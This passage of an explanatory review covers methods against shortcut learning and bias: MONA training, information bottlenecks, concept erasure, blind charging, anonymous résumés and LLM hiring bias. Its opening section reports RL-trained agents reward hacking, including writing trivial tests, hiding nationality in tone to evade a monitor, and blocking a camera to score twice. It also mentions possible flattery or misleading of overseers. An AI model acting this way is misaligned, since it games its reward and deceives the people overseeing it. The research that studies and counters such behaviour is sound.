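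The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether each one was valid and correct, not on how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Under MONA, the reward for the code did not affect how the model learned to write tests. The measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

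In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, so training created a proxy for the missing feature. In one example, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's decisions were about as accurate as possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect them.

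The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with another box could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the released data to report results for neural network agents. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

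### What MONA gives up and what it leaves possible

MONA prevents an agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a mistake. They prove that MONA loses no performance if the overseer's approval exactly matches the long-term value of acting optimally. If the approval matches the value of following an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Human overseers usually can't provide such exact estimates. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

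A compromise is to count rewards a few steps ahead. In tests on the grid, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but it also made agents more likely to block the camera.

The approval must also not depend on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The agent went back to conveying nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. If the overseer bases approval on the rewards the agent later earns, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

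Heath replaced the grid's perfect overseer with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything also rarely hacks its reward, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

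MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output, a trick Zhong and colleagues found in coding agents. It could also flatter a user in a single reply, or mislead the overseer about its current action, since approval is part of its reward. Developers can make the steps short enough for an overseer to judge, but then more of the planning depends on the overseer's foresight.

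Hacks that take several steps also remain possible, because MONA removes the agent's incentive to set them up but not its ability to do so. If blocking the camera earned approval for some unrelated reason, the agent would learn to do it, and the second box would then earn it a point in a single step.

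## What do information bottlenecks and erasure remove?

Truncation works only when the unwanted information is stored separately from the rest. Inside a network it usually isn't, because the bird and the background both affect the same list of numbers, called the representation, from which later layers compute the answer. A developer can still use an information bottleneck to limit the total information in the representation, or concept erasure to limit what it contains about one named attribute.

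### Paying for bits about the input

The bottleneck objective dates from a 1999 proposal by Tishby and colleagues. If *X* is the input, *Y* the label and *Z* the representation, training should maximize

*I*(*Z*;*Y*) − β · *I*(*Z*;*X*),

where *I* is mutual information. The first term rewards every bit that the representation carries about the label. The second charges a price β for every bit it carries about the input.

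Neither term is practical to compute for a large network, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds that a network can optimize. An encoder network reads the input *x* and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the representation. The system draws the actual numbers *z* at random from those bell curves, and a decoder network *q* turns them into a probability for each label. Over *N* examples, training minimizes

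(1/*N*) Σ [ E(−log *q*(*y*ₙ|*z*)) + β · KL(*p*(*z*|*x*ₙ) ‖ *r*(*z*)) ].

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over the random draws. Lowering it raises a lower bound on *I*(*Z*;*Y*). In the second term, *p*(*z*|*x*ₙ) is the distribution that the encoder produces for one input, and *r*(*z*) is a fixed distribution used for every input. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and its average is an upper bound on *I*(*Z*;*X*). If the encoder produced *r* for every picture, the second term would be zero and the representation would carry no information about the picture.

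Adding noise reduces the number of bits the representation uses. Suppose *r* is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder gives one number a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that number uses 3.3 bits. With a standard deviation of 1, it uses only 0.7 bits, but the decoder receives a much less precise number. Training therefore favours adding noise to every detail that the decoder can do without.

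### Why the shortcut survives compression

The decoder can't easily do without a shortcut. In the two-clue example, the shortcut carries 0.714 bits about the label, the core clue 0.531, and the two together 0.829. Each clue alone is one bit about the input. Together they are 1.584 bits rather than two, because they agree 86% of the time. The objective then ranks the four possible choices as follows:

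| What the representation keeps | Bits about the label | Bits about the input | Best choice when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues | 0.829 | 1.584 | below 0.20 |
| Shortcut only | 0.714 | 1 | 0.20 to 0.71 |
| Core clue only | 0.531 | 1 | never |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | above 0.71 |

A representation with room for only one clue keeps the shortcut. Even when it keeps both, the best predictor still relies on the shortcut, so it fails after conditions change whenever the penalty on retained information is below 0.71. Noisy copies retain less information about the clues, but for the same amount retained, a noisy copy of the shortcut carries more bits about the label than a noisy copy of the core clue.

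Compression removes whatever doesn't help predict the training label, but a spurious feature does help, by definition. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied the smallest summary of the input that keeps everything it reveals about the label, which is what a bottleneck aims for. They proved that this summary can contain spurious features, or lack core ones, even when the correct label for any given input never changes. If every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand, one bit is enough to tell them apart, and that bit could describe either the ground or the animal.

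The summary is safe if the training data include every kind of input the model will receive, such as cows on sand, and the relationship between input and label stays the same. The two-clue example meets the first condition but not the second, because when the clues disagree, the core clue is right 32% of the time in training and 99% of the time after the change.

One experiment suggests that heavy compression may be a sign of a shortcut. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, with a small white patch in the corner of every even training digit. An upper bound on *I*(*Z*;*X*) first rose, then fell sharply as the network began to rely on the patch, while the network's loss on digits without the patch increased. When only some of the even digits had the patch, the final bound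 was lower if more of them had it. The calculation applies to idealized networks of infinite width, and the digit comparison used 1,000 training points, so this is weak evidence about large models.

### The case for untargeted compression

An information bottleneck doesn't require a list of biases. Alemi and colleagues note that an earlier method required the user to specify the sensitive parts of the input, while theirs can find irrelevant parts automatically. This helps with the many details nobody would think to name, such as sensor noise or the exact slant of a handwritten stroke.

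*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) cites a 2017 result by Achille and Soatto about nuisances, which affect the input but are independent of the label. If a representation keeps everything about the label, it can hold no more bits about a nuisance than it holds about the input. Reducing the bits it holds about the input therefore leaves less room for nuisances. A shortcut isn't a nuisance in this sense, because it depends on the label in the training data.

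Models can also use nuisances to memorize individual examples, and there is modest evidence that discarding nuisances helps prevent this. On handwritten digits without a planted shortcut, Alemi and colleagues reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13% with an information bottleneck. The best representations carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about each picture. When β was very low, the network overfitted. When β was above about 0.01, the error rose steeply because the representation no longer carried the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

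Penalizing memorization doesn't necessarily favour the core feature. In the boat example, a model that relies on blue has fewer exceptions to memorize than one that relies on the hull, so a penalty for each memorized photograph is larger in total for the model that relies on the hull.

Later methods therefore add something to the bottleneck. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) points out that the standard objective relies on future inputs resembling the training data, and can filter out useful signals when a few others already predict the label well. The paper adds a second representation for nuisances and pushes every signal correlated with the label into the original one. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025) uses a bottleneck only to remove noise, then a separate learned mask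 to divide what is left into causal and shortcut features. Other methods combine the bottleneck with a requirement that the representation's link to the label hold in every environment.

### Charging for one named attribute

If the developer can name the shortcut, the penalty can apply only to information about it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that general compression can't guarantee to remove a bias because its objective doesn't refer to the bias. Their objective subtracts λ times the mutual information between the reward model's prediction and an attribute *A*, such as length.

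One way to estimate how much information a representation carries about an attribute *A* is to train a small extra network to predict *A* from the representation. The estimate, which is used as a penalty, is the average log-probability the network gives to each example's true attribute, minus the average it gives to attributes taken from across the batch. Suppose the attribute is a fair coin flip and the network is right 90% of the time, with 90% confidence. The penalty is 1.27 bits, above the true information of 0.53 bits. If the network can only guess, the penalty is zero. The penalty is a reliable upper limit on the information only when the network predicts the attribute about as well as possible.

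A penalty on the shortcut can also remove the core clue, because both are correlated with the label. In the two-clue example, the core clue alone carries 0.416 bits about the shortcut. If training maximizes *I*(*Z*;*Y*) − λ·*I*(*Z*;*A*), keeping only the core clue is the best of the four choices when λ is between 0.51 and 1.28. Above 1.28, keeping nothing is best.

*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) instead measures the information among examples with the same label, written *I*(*Z*;*A*|*Y*). Among boats, the hull clue gives no information about whether the picture contains blue, so keeping it adds no penalty. Keeping only the core clue is then the best choice at every penalty strength λ above 1.04.

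### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training also uses a second network, called the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from the representation. The encoder learns to lower the main task's loss while raising the adversary's. In practice, a layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's training signal by −λ on the way back, so updates that would have made the attribute easier to predict make it harder.

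When the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the attribute seems to have gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this by freezing the encoder and training a new network, the attacker, on its output. The data were tweets, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the other whether it mentioned another user. The attacker's accuracy, in percent, was:

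| Main task | Attribute | Without an adversary | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

When the task was predicting sentiment and the attribute to remove was race, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy and the attacker with 56.0%, although the two had the same architecture and the same data. On tweets neither had seen before, the attacker reached 59.7%. Larger adversaries, stronger penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely.

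A likely reason is that the encoder only has to defeat the adversary as it stands at each step. It can do so by encoding the information in a form that this adversary can't detect but a new network can learn to find. The encoders here were small recurrent networks, which are now obsolete, but testing the removal still requires a different network from the one that guided it.

### Removing directions

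Another approach leaves the encoder alone and edits its output with simple geometry. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation. Its weight vector *w* points in the direction it uses.
2. Remove that direction from every representation, replacing *x* with *x* − *w*(*w*·*x*)/‖*w*‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no linear classifier beats guessing.

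One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute. But each round also deletes any other information along the direction it removes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, which removed the direction between the groups' averages, prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the rest of the space less.

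*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", showed why erasure should target average representations. It proved that no linear predictor of an attribute can do better than a constant one, under any convex loss, exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. To see why equal averages are enough, group the examples by attribute value. A linear predictor's average output on a group equals its output at the group's average representation. With a convex loss, the average loss on the group is at least the loss at that average output. So if all groups share the same average, always predicting that one output does at least as well.

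The edit that achieves this is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*X*]).

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the overall average and multiplies by *W*, which rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions. *P* keeps only the part correlated with the attribute, *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the result is subtracted from *x*. Among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, and that meet the guarantee, this one changes the representations least, as measured by average squared distance.

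LEACE can delete far fewer dimensions than nullspace projection. When both were used to remove information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

### A linear guarantee on the two clues

Suppose a representation consists of the two clues, written as +1 if they point to "boat" and −1 if they don't. Applying LEACE to the shortcut leaves one number, the core clue minus 0.72 times the shortcut:

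| Core clue | Shortcut | Share in training | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 43% | 0.28 |
| +1 | −1 | 7% | 1.72 |
| −1 | +1 | 7% | −1.72 |
| −1 | −1 | 43% | −0.28 |

The average is zero whether the shortcut is +1 or −1, so the guarantee holds. A linear classifier retrained on this number predicts "boat" when the number is positive, which is when the core clue points to a boat. Its accuracy is 90% both in training and after the change, so the erasure has worked for this classifier.

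A nonlinear classifier can treat each of the four values separately. The shortcut is +1 when the value is 0.28 or −1.72, so the classifier can fully recover the attribute. If the developer retrains such a classifier to predict the label, it again follows the shortcut and scores 95% in training and 5% afterwards.

If a probing classifier can't recover the attribute, that shows only that this class of predictor failed on this data. Erasure limits what a model can use only if everything downstream of the edit belongs to the class of predictors that the guarantee covers. That condition fails when the edited representation goes into further layers of a neural network.

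### Decodable is not the same as used

A successful probe doesn't prove much about the model's behaviour either, because later layers may not use the direction that encodes the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg recovered race from the sentiment model with 64.5% accuracy even though race was unrelated to sentiment in the training data, so using it would not obviously have helped the model predict sentiment.

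A researcher can test whether a model uses an attribute by erasing it and seeing what changes. The LEACE paper did this with parts of speech in BERT, one layer at a time. Earlier research had found that linear probes predict parts of speech best from the early layers. But erasing them there made little difference to BERT's ability to fill in missing words, while erasing them at layer 11 of 12 reduced accuracy the most.

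The size of the edit matters in such tests. The same paper erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model relied on parts of speech. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24 because it also damaged other features, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated this reliance.

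### What LEACE leaves behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on four pretrained image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA. It measured how reliably an attacker ranks faces with the attribute above faces without it, where guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the guarantee requires. On new faces, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55, because the averages in a finite sample don't exactly match those in new data. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

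LEACE can also leave information about the shortcut within a single class, a second gap that nonlinearity doesn't explain. In the two-clue example, the number that LEACE leaves has the same average over all photographs whether or not the shortcut points to a boat. Among boats alone, it averages 0.08 when the shortcut points to a boat and 1.52 when it doesn't, so even a linear classifier can tell these two groups apart.

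He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable whenever the label and the attribute are correlated. The overall covariance between the representation and the attribute is the sum of two parts. One comes from differences within each label, and the other arises because the representation predicts the label and the label predicts the attribute. If the second part isn't zero, the total can be zero only if the first part cancels it. An edit can therefore hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each label only if it also destroys the linear signal for the task. A similar conflict applies to perfect nonlinear erasure.

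Their medical case shows how an audit can miss this. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a treatment for it. The tube is also a known shortcut for this diagnosis, since about 88% of X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, attackers who saw only the representation still scored 0.771 at detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before erasure. The attackers' score across all patients was 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so an audit that made only that comparison would suggest nothing extra leaked.

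The researchers' alternative removes the difference in averages separately within each diagnosis. It left about the same leakage within diagnoses (0.767) but reduced task performance much less. A linear classifier's score for detecting a collapsed lung was 0.907 on the original representations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the alternative. The method needs labels for both the diagnosis and the tube. Each fitting sample had only about 100 tubes among the healthy lungs, so the method's estimate for that group was rough. Another published defence, which subtracts the attribute's overall effect from each representation, increased leakage, raising a neural network's score within diagnoses by 0.07 to 0.14 above its score on the unedited data.

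### Erasing against nonlinear attackers

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" conjectures that no practical method can protect an attribute from every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted in the representation, so nobody could find it to remove it. Methods from 2025 and 2026 do considerably better than that worst case.

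In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase an attribute from a representation by minimizing the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion between them. The criterion adds up the squared covariances between smooth nonlinear functions of the representation and of the attribute, so it can detect more than the straight-line relationships that ordinary covariance detects. With suitable functions, it is zero only if the representation and attribute are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to lower the criterion for the attribute while keeping it high for the task, rearranges the result so that task information is easier to find, and repeats.

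On fine-tuned BERT representations, the best earlier methods left nonlinear attackers 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on three datasets. Without fine-tuning, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator brought the strongest attacker tested close to chance in every case and preserved more of the task at each level of erasure.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that learns a projection and lets the developer choose how many dimensions to keep. In some configurations, attackers trying to recover the erased attribute had nearly random accuracy, and the attribute was harder to recover when fewer dimensions remained. Strong linear signals interfered with the nonlinear erasure, and a version that runs in stages did better. All these results cover only the attackers that the researchers tried, so a better attacker might still recover the attribute.

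How much useful information erasure removes depends on how closely that information is tied to the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited representation and the attribute, and derives an upper limit on how much other information can survive it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) simulates three useful quantities, two independent of the attribute and one made increasingly dependent on it. Leakage stayed at chance throughout. The two independent quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third gradually became harder to recover.

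Akbari and colleagues found that erasure did less harm to other predictions when they used more capable language models. When they used Obliviator to erase gender from representations of short biographies, predictions of each person's profession worsened less with Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both from 2024 or earlier, than with BERT. They attribute this to the newer models separating gender and profession more cleanly.

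In one test, researchers skewed the sample so that up to 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and up to 80% of the sad tweets were in Standard American English, then erased the dialect. The more skewed the sample, the more accuracy on sentiment the method lost to hide the dialect equally well. Models learn shortcuts from this kind of skew, so erasure reduces accuracy most on the data where developers have the most reason to use it.

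## Does hiding protected attributes make decisions fairer?

Many of the erasure experiments tried to remove race or gender. These are protected attributes, meaning a law or policy forbids basing decisions on them. The simplest way to follow such a rule is to hide the attribute from the decision-maker, which is called fairness through unawareness, or blindness. It is a form of masking, and both people and models can use it.

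The strongest argument for hiding protected attributes is equal treatment. If two files differ only in the protected attribute, hiding it makes them identical, so the decision-maker has no basis for treating them differently. This holds even if nobody has measured the decision-maker's bias or knows which group it favours.

Hiding race from prosecutors also makes the ban on racially motivated decisions easier to apply. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, point out that a decision motivated by race violates the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, but that defendants can rarely prove the motive. The last time the Supreme Court found that officials had violated the clause in enforcing a criminal law was in 1886. Since 1996, defendants seeking the government's evidence have effectively had to show first that prosecutors spared similar suspects. Checking what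 was in a file is much easier than proving a motive, and a prosecutor who doesn't know a suspect's race can't use it directly.

### Proxies and missing context

A predictor that never receives a protected attribute can still be biased through correlated inputs, as Zhao and Gordon (2019) note in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. The earlier calculation showed that a good proxy can restore most of a masked shortcut's effect. A person's file may contain many proxies, such as an address, a school or a list of hobbies, and some of them are also relevant to the decision.

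The other main objection is that the attribute can help a decision-maker interpret the rest of the file. Suppose that gaps in work history usually signal a weak candidate in the majority group, but that good minority candidates often have them because other employers discriminate. An employer has 1,000 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Share who would do the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no gap | 720 | 70% |
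| Majority, gap | 80 | 40% |
| Minority, no gap | 120 | 70% |
| Minority, gap | 80 | 65% |

The employer interviews anyone with at least a 60% chance of doing well. If the employer knows each applicant's group, it interviews 90% of majority applicants and all minority applicants. Without that information, it sees only that applicants with gaps succeed 52.5% of the time, and rejects them all. The majority's interview rate stays at 90%, but the minority's falls to 60%, and the employer misses 52 minority applicants who would have done well.

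But the employer who knows each applicant's group treats two identical résumés differently because of ethnicity, which the equal-treatment argument forbids. People who value equal treatment for its own sake may accept the loss from hiding ethnicity, while those who judge a procedure by its results probably won't. A prejudiced employer could use knowledge of ethnicity to reject every minority applicant. Whether hiding an attribute helps a group therefore depends partly on how the decision-maker would have used it.

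### The cost of equal approval rates

Hiding a protected attribute doesn't make approval rates equal across groups. Equal rates are a separate goal called demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of group membership. Perfectly erasing the attribute from the model's representation would achieve it, because no decision based only on the edited representation could depend on the group.

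Zhao and Gordon proved that parity has a minimum cost when the groups' base rates differ. A base rate is the share of a group whose correct label is "yes". If predictions are independent of group membership, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let the base rates be *p*₀ and *p*₁. Under parity, the model says "yes" to the same share *r* of each group.
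2. In the first group, the share of "yes" predictions differs from the share of correct "yes" labels by |*p*₀ − *r*|. Each wrong prediction can account for only one person's worth of that difference, so the error rate is at least |*p*₀ − *r*|.
3. By the same reasoning, the second group's error rate is at least |*p*₁ − *r*|.
4. Going from *p*₀ to *r* and then to *p*₁ can't be shorter than going straight from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |*p*₀ − *p*₁|.

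Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in group B. A lender who approves 50 in each group must reject at least 10 people in A who would repay, and approve at least 10 in B who wouldn't. A lender who approves 60 in each could make no errors in A but would make at least 20 in B. Whenever the lender approves the same number in each group, the two error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

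Average accuracy can hide these errors. If B makes up a tenth of applicants, approving 60% of each group could give an average error rate of 2%, with every error in B. By the same argument, approximate parity, such as approving 55% of A and 45% of B, lowers the minimum total of the two groups' error rates from 20% to 10%.

Hiding group membership can greatly increase the errors needed to equalize approval rates. In a hypothetical case, a lender sees only a perfect forecast of whether each person will repay. Following the forecast produces no errors but approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Without knowing anyone's group, the lender can equalize those rates only by ignoring the forecast and approving the same share of good and bad risks. The share of good risks rejected and the share of bad risks approved then add up to 100%, compared with 20% for a lender who also knows the groups.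 Someone who wants equal approval rates may therefore have reason to oppose hiding group membership.

### Race-blind charging

In many US jurisdictions, prosecutors decide whether to charge a suspect largely from a written police report. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested blind charging in one large county. Their software replaced names, places, mentions of race, and hair and eye colour with neutral labels, so the prosecutor could still follow who did what. The prosecutor recorded a provisional decision based on this version. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file, made the final decision and explained any change in writing.

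The researchers checked the redaction by measuring how reliably a person or a model could rank cases with a Black suspect above cases without one. Guessing would score 0.5. A member of the team who read the redacted reports scored 0.65 when judging cases one at a time and 0.70 when comparing pairs. A model scored 0.63 from the alleged offence alone, 0.75 from the redacted file and 0.92 from the full one. The redaction hid most of the clues, but the model used some that the human reader had missed.

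Prosecutors completed just over 400 blind reviews. They eventually charged 57% of those cases, compared with 52% of the other cases. Supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with a blind review as without one (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4).

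That interval is consistent with a sizeable effect in either direction. The county was also a poor place to test for an effect, because six years of earlier decisions had shown no statistically significant difference by race after similar adjustments. Prosecutors changed their provisional decision in 144 of 416 cases (35%) once they saw the full file, so race could still influence the final decision even if redaction at the first stage were perfect.

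In 2022, California passed a law requiring all the state's prosecutors to make an initial race-blind decision. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) evaluated a newer version of the software, called bc2, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on 1,067 police reports from across the country, only 3.3% still contained any of the details that the law requires prosecutors to hide: names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour.

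Those deletions still left many clues to race. On 1,445 reports, the researchers estimated how reliably someone could rank non-white suspects above white ones within the same county:

| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| Report without the details the law covers | 0.702 |
| Report without those details, locations, hairstyles or eye colour | 0.627 |
| County, alleged offence and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

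The last row is roughly what any prosecutor must know. Relative to that baseline, the legally required deletions removed about 41% of the signal, and the additional deletions bc2 makes by default removed 43% of what was left. The scores come from a language model's ratings of possible clues, so experienced prosecutors may be better or worse at guessing.

Some of the remaining clues are also evidence. Walia and colleagues argue that a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English should probably be left as spoken, because the prosecutor needs an accurate account. They also warn that a prosecutor who can't see race may assume that every suspect belongs to the group most common in local cases, and so treat everyone worse.

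None of this shows whether blind charging changes who gets charged. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* describes plans for a randomized trial in up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that their team had recently completed a randomized trial, but didn't give its results.

### Anonymous job applications

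Hiring provides stronger experimental evidence, including a clear case of harm. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied a programme run by France's public employment service in 2009 and 2010. The service invited firms with more than 50 employees, and 1,005 firms (62%) accepted. For each job, an agent first selected suitable applicants. A random draw then decided whether the firm received their ordinary résumés or anonymous ones, which left out the name, address, photograph, nationality, gender, age and family details.

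The researchers followed 1,268 applicants and counted them as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports in its summary *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* that the gap in interview rates between majority and minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points with ordinary résumés and 13 points with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring rates widened by 3.7 points. Firms held as many interviews and made as many job offers as before, so anonymity changed who got them.

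As in the worked example, the likely reason is that anonymous résumés still showed gaps in candidates' work histories but hid the context for them. Firms that volunteered were already more favourable to minority candidates than firms that declined, and they gave less weight to gaps when they knew a candidate was from a minority. This result doesn't show what would happen at firms that discriminate against minorities, and as J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* notes, a compulsory scheme might work differently. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of the experiment.

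Hiding protected attributes has helped in other settings. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research showing that blind auditions made orchestras more likely to select women, and that anonymous résumés brought women and minorities more interviews. They also cite a finding that the benefit disappeared at the interview stage, where employers meet the candidates. One explanation consistent with these results is that blindness stops decision-makers from using the attribute, whether they were using it to a group's benefit or harm.

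### Language models that screen applicants

Language models no longer consistently favour the groups that human employers have tended to favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent paired applications to 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found advantages for women and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled candidates. These effects were about as large as the effect of an extra six months to a year of education. Hiding race from such models would often lower Black applicants' chances, though it would still make treatment more equal.

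Removing names from résumés may not hide a candidate's ethnicity or gender from a language model. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés they wrote for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.925 to 0.997 at identifying ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 at identifying gender. Their hiring judgements tended to favour résumés with details typical of Chinese and white men, although the qualifications were the same.

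For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the ethnicity score fell from 0.972 to 0.130 after the researchers removed all four kinds of detail, and nearly all of the drop came when they removed languages. But they always removed languages last, so the test couldn't measure how much the other details reveal on their own. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, therefore gave all 620 Australian résumés the same language entry. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time from descriptions of interests and community work. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the clues were faint.

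Recognizing an applicant's background had no detectable effect on how these models screened them. When the models scored résumés out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points. A large gap appeared when the researchers forced the models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, but it vanished once the models could declare a tie. Forced choices may therefore have exaggerated bias in some audits. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choices alone can't explain their results. The two experiments differed in country, clues and models, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

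In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried to neutralize the attribute inside the model instead. They first showed that telling a model to ignore race and gender does not reliably prevent bias. Such instructions almost eliminated bias when the prompts were simple. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent demographics reversed the decision.

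Their method resembles the linear erasure described earlier. At each layer, it finds the direction between the model's average internal values for two groups, such as Black and white people. It then sets every vector's position along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages, whereas nullspace projection would set it to zero. If the groups average −1 and 3, for example, every vector moves to 1. In the four open-weight models tested, this usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

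The method also worked when the researchers replaced names with a proxy for race, membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black institution such as Howard University or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions. The edit greatly reduced this bias, even though the researchers had derived the directions from separate texts that didn't involve colleges. Deleting names can't remove this bias, because the model infers race from the rest of the résumé.

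This is good evidence that the edit reduced race and gender gaps in those hiring tests. It doesn't show that the models lost all information about the attributes, and the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, on résumés for IT jobs. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the internal signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups even when the models' decisions didn't directly show a difference. So even if hiring rates are equal in one test, a gap could appear when the prompt or the job changes, as it did when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details.

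### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

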